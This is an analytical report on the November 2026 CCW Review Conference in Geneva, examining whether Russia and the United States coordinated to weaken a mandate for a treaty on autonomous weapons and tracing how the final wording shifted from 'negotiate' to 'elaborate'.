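If the two governments had agreed in advance to prevent treaty negotiations, they would probably have supported each other's delaying tactics, or at least kept quiet about them. They would also have had a reason to propose the same alternative to a treaty. They had the chance to do both in November.

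### Russia's block on the agenda

The dispute over procedure began the week before the Review Conference. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and one on mines and booby traps, ended without adopting their agendas. Magnus Løvold describes the meetings in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but he links much of his account to UN recordings.

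Russia refused to approve the agendas unless observers spoke only in a single segment at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party reported a breach, the whole segment had to stop. For example, if the European Union's delegate had mentioned civilians killed by a Russian drone and one government had called the remark political, the Red Cross would have lost its turn to speak next about landmine clearance.

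Russia was aiming at the EU, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian delegate complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status". Ireland replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and Germany objected that one delegation would take over powers that belong to a meeting's president. The United States also objected to the conditions, as did Panama and the United Kingdom.

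Russia went ahead anyway and blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties got around this by meeting informally, but Russia kept out observers, including the EU, according to Politico reporting cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

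Varella described this tactic at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, and the two meetings Russia stopped this way in 2026 were about other weapons, so Russia had not invented it for autonomous weapons. The block took time away from treaty supporters and moved the talks behind closed doors, where outsiders could no longer record who objected to what. Russia may have welcomed both effects, but its quarrel with the EU is enough to explain the block.

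The American objection matters more to the question of coordination. If the United States had wanted the conference to run out of time, it could have said nothing and let Russia take the blame. It had also opposed Russia over observers in July 2022, so this was a lasting disagreement. That makes a common strategy for the whole conference unlikely. The two delegations could still have cooperated on the text later in the week, since one can dislike the other's tactics and share its view of a paragraph.

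### Five years or two

The United States brought its own plan to Geneva, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia, United States expected to oppose placing limits on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters story from the morning the conference opened. It proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement and argued that international law already provides a framework for warfare. Under this plan, the parties might not have considered a treaty again until the next Review Conference, in about 2031.

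The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, which would have produced a text by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report on the conference's final days, a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed the protocol by 2028.

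The Associated Press reported that seven countries had also called for negotiations before the conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. By the middle of the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were among the CCW's 128 parties, they made up about 77% of the total.

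Russia had not publicly stated its position when the conference opened, according to the Reuters story. In September, Russia had said it wanted the expert group to continue under a new mandate, but it gave no timetable. The reports of the conference describe the five-year plan as an American proposal and do not mention Russian support for it.

If the two governments had shared a strategy, Russia could easily have supported the plan, because it would have postponed a treaty for years. But the plan would also have committed Russia to work on voluntary guidelines, which it distrusted as a Western project. Such guidelines suited the United States better than Russia, although both preferred them to a treaty.

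### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By Thursday evening the main parts of the protocol proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. Over the next day and a half, supporters of a treaty gave up one term after another. The table is based on Løvold's account of the closed talks.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
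| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without the presumption |
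| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no reference to prohibitions and restrictions |

Removing the word "protocol" made the largest legal difference. A protocol is a treaty, so a mandate to negotiate one decides in advance that the result will bind the states that join it. With a "presumption of a protocol", a treaty would still have been the expected result, and opponents would have had to argue for something weaker. Without that presumption, supporters had to convince the group that the result should be a treaty, and any opponent could block them.

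The delegates also argued about what the instrument would contain. Under the Thursday draft, the instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This was close to the legal position Washington and Moscow shared.

On Friday Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters story, published in The Straits Times. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator points to limits set at home to win concessions abroad, but they could not check whether the limits were real. Pressing Russia would have ended the conference without a decision if they were, and Russia might still have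 refused even if they were invented.

Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 text because it included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is striking because the deleted phrase describes what CCW protocols normally contain, and the treaty's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

The American role on the last night is less clear. Løvold writes that both countries were "chipping away at the text" during the week and that the majority made its concessions to win over both, but in discussing the final wording he attributes the objections only to Russia. The United States may have been willing to accept "negotiate" once the instrument's legal status was open. It may equally have disliked the word and left Russia to oppose it.

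The most direct sign of contact between the two delegations is a Reuters description of Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the 6 p.m. Friday deadline approached. Reuters does not report what they discussed. As president, Thöni needed the consent of both reluctant governments and had good reason to bring them together, so the huddle shows that they were negotiating over the same text but does not establish whether they were coordinating.

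Treaty supporters gave way because they feared ending with nothing. Stanciuc recounts that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on Friday. Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

### What the conference adopted

The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, based on humanitarian law. An expert group has until 2028 to present its results. According to Stanciuc, the decision leaves out the words "legally binding" but does not exclude a treaty. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the task as suggesting regulations that could be legally binding or optional.

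This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the expert group only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The group now has to produce the instrument itself. In 2023 the parties avoided the question of whether it should be a treaty, and that question is still open.

"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" here, since Russia accepted "elaborate" and refused "negotiate", but it doesn't prevent a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal Russia had sponsored, and the committee's work ended in a treaty. However, that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the autonomous weapons mandate names only an instrument.

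The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the decision "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, spoke of a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press. She acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. She urged states to start work immediately (KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

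Switzerland had led the talks and Nakamitsu's office supports the UN's disarmament work, so both had an interest in presenting the result as a success. A diplomat quoted anonymously by Reuters was more measured, saying in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

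Critics thought the same open wording would lead to more delay. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought it cast doubt on whether the CCW was still a workable place to negotiate.

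The deadline is short and a protocol is still possible, as the favourable reading holds, but the critics explain the incentives better. Any government that opposes a treaty can again refuse its consent in 2028, and nothing in the new mandate makes refusing harder. Amnesty International's *Geneva* records that the previous Review Conference, in 2021, also failed to agree on rules after Russian and American opposition.

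Some supporters of a treaty had already been looking for a route outside the CCW. Løvold reports that two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer that she did not expect Moscow or Washington to accept legal restrictions in the CCW. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, modelled partly on the landmine treaty.

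### Where the two governments differed

| Question | United States | Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | Objected to Russia's conditions | Wanted to confine them to one segment that any party could stop | Informal talks without observers |
| Timetable | Five years | No public proposal before the conference | Report in 2028 |
| Legal status | Non-binding | Had resisted binding proposals before | Left open |
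| The word "negotiate" | No specific objection reported on the last night | Refused it | "Elaborate" |

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought", a process without commitments in which either can veto binding rules. That is largely true of Russia, which removed the words it had reportedly objected to, but less true of the United States. The Americans wanted five years and got two. They also wanted the parties to aim for a non-binding agreement, but the final decision leaves a treaty possible.

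The result is closer to a European proposal. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that the United Kingdom, Germany and France wanted to negotiate an instrument whose legal status would remain open. The parties adopted roughly that, but with a weaker verb than "negotiate". Friday night's drafts also included the idea of combining binding and non-binding parts, which resembled the "hybrid document" France had called for.

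Both governments would not commit to binding rules, and both kept the ability to block them later. They did not need to agree with each other to keep that veto, since the old mandate already required consensus and every other party has the same veto.

News reports generally put more of the responsibility on Russia. Reuters wrote that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, and the Associated Press reported that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". In September the accounts had described the two delegations as roughly equal partners in the deletions. The change may reflect how the delegations behaved, but Russia's fight over the agenda also made it more visible as an obstacle. However, an article by the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, excerpted by Ziegler, singled out the United States among the governments that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

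### Other governments that resisted binding rules

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel joined the United States in resisting binding rules. Four of these are treaty allies of the United States, and Israel is a close partner. None is an ally of Russia. The United States therefore had considerable support without Russia, and describing the dispute as two rivals against the world leaves out most of the governments on their side.

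These governments did not all want the same thing. South Korea had been ready to accept the chair's draft in September, and was evidently willing to accept safeguards in a non-binding report but not a commitment to a treaty. The United States and Russia resisted both. Türkiye had also objected to parts of the draft.

Israel opposed binding rules the most openly. Reuters listed it with the United States and Russia among the arms-producing countries that opposed them, and it had voted with both countries against the General Assembly's resolution in 2025.

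India's position is less clear. Its General Assembly votes had moved from opposition to support by 2025, but in September 2026 it resisted making every control measure mandatory. India was cautious about detailed obligations, but this record is weak evidence of how it would vote on a treaty.

China, the other of the three largest military powers, took a different public position from the United States and Russia. According to the *Guardian*, it favoured a new protocol or was open to one, although a protocol on China's narrow terms might leave most of its arsenal unrestricted. Even so, the United States and Russia could not count on China to share the blame for opposing strict rules.

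Britain, France and Germany took a position between the two camps. France and Germany had joined a call for treaty negotiations in October, but in November they supported a proposal that would leave the question open. They may have wanted a compromise that Washington could accept, or had their own doubts about a treaty. Britain backed the same proposal, although the EU diplomats counted it among the opponents of binding rules. This suggests that the proposal appealed to governments with quite different aims.

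"Overlapping opposition" describes the two governments' positions in September and November better than "alliance", the word ynet used for their September cooperation. Both governments, among several others, would not accept binding rules, and they sometimes objected to the same words. Allies promise each other support, but neither government is known to have promised the other anything. In November the United States publicly criticised Russia's tactics, and Russia apparently did not adopt the American plan.

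### How analysts explain the overlap

The East Asia Institute, a think tank in South Korea, published an analysis on 27 September, the day after the *Washington Post* reported the deletions. According to a summary by 凤凰网, the institute said the Trump administration's scepticism of international oversight of AI had converged with Russia's distrust of multilateral rules led by the West. It added that the two countries share a privileged position in arms control, as permanent members of the UN Security Council and nuclear-weapon states.

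The first part of this explanation fits the two governments' statements in November 2025, when both opposed the UN resolution on military AI that Klare described. It is also consistent with their disagreements that month, because governments that distrust different things can reject the same treaty and still argue about the EU's right to speak.

The second part is less convincing. China, France and the United Kingdom also have nuclear weapons and are permanent members of the Security Council, but they took more flexible positions than Russia. South Korea, Japan and Türkiye have neither nuclear weapons nor permanent seats, yet they reportedly resisted binding rules. A privileged position may make a government more confident that it can refuse such rules, but it doesn't determine whether the government wants to refuse them.

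Kyle Volpi Hiebert concentrates on the American side in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI. Hiebert sees a "desire for unfettered access to new weapons technology" and connects it to the outlook of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". This helps explain why the US delegation pressed harder in 2026, but it explains less about earlier years, when American diplomats under both Trump and Biden rejected a treaty.

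On the last day of the conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute gave a harsher explanation, telling Reuters that the states blocking progress were acting "in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". Companies that make autonomous weapons stand to gain from weak rules, but Reuters quoted no evidence from Hehir that they had shaped either government's position.

凤凰网 also mentions an unattributed analysis that the two governments want to keep the power to write rules for AI weapons themselves instead of leaving it to the UN. This fits the American preference for talks outside the UN, but it fits Russia's position less well, because Russia had wanted to move the discussion of military AI to a different UN body.
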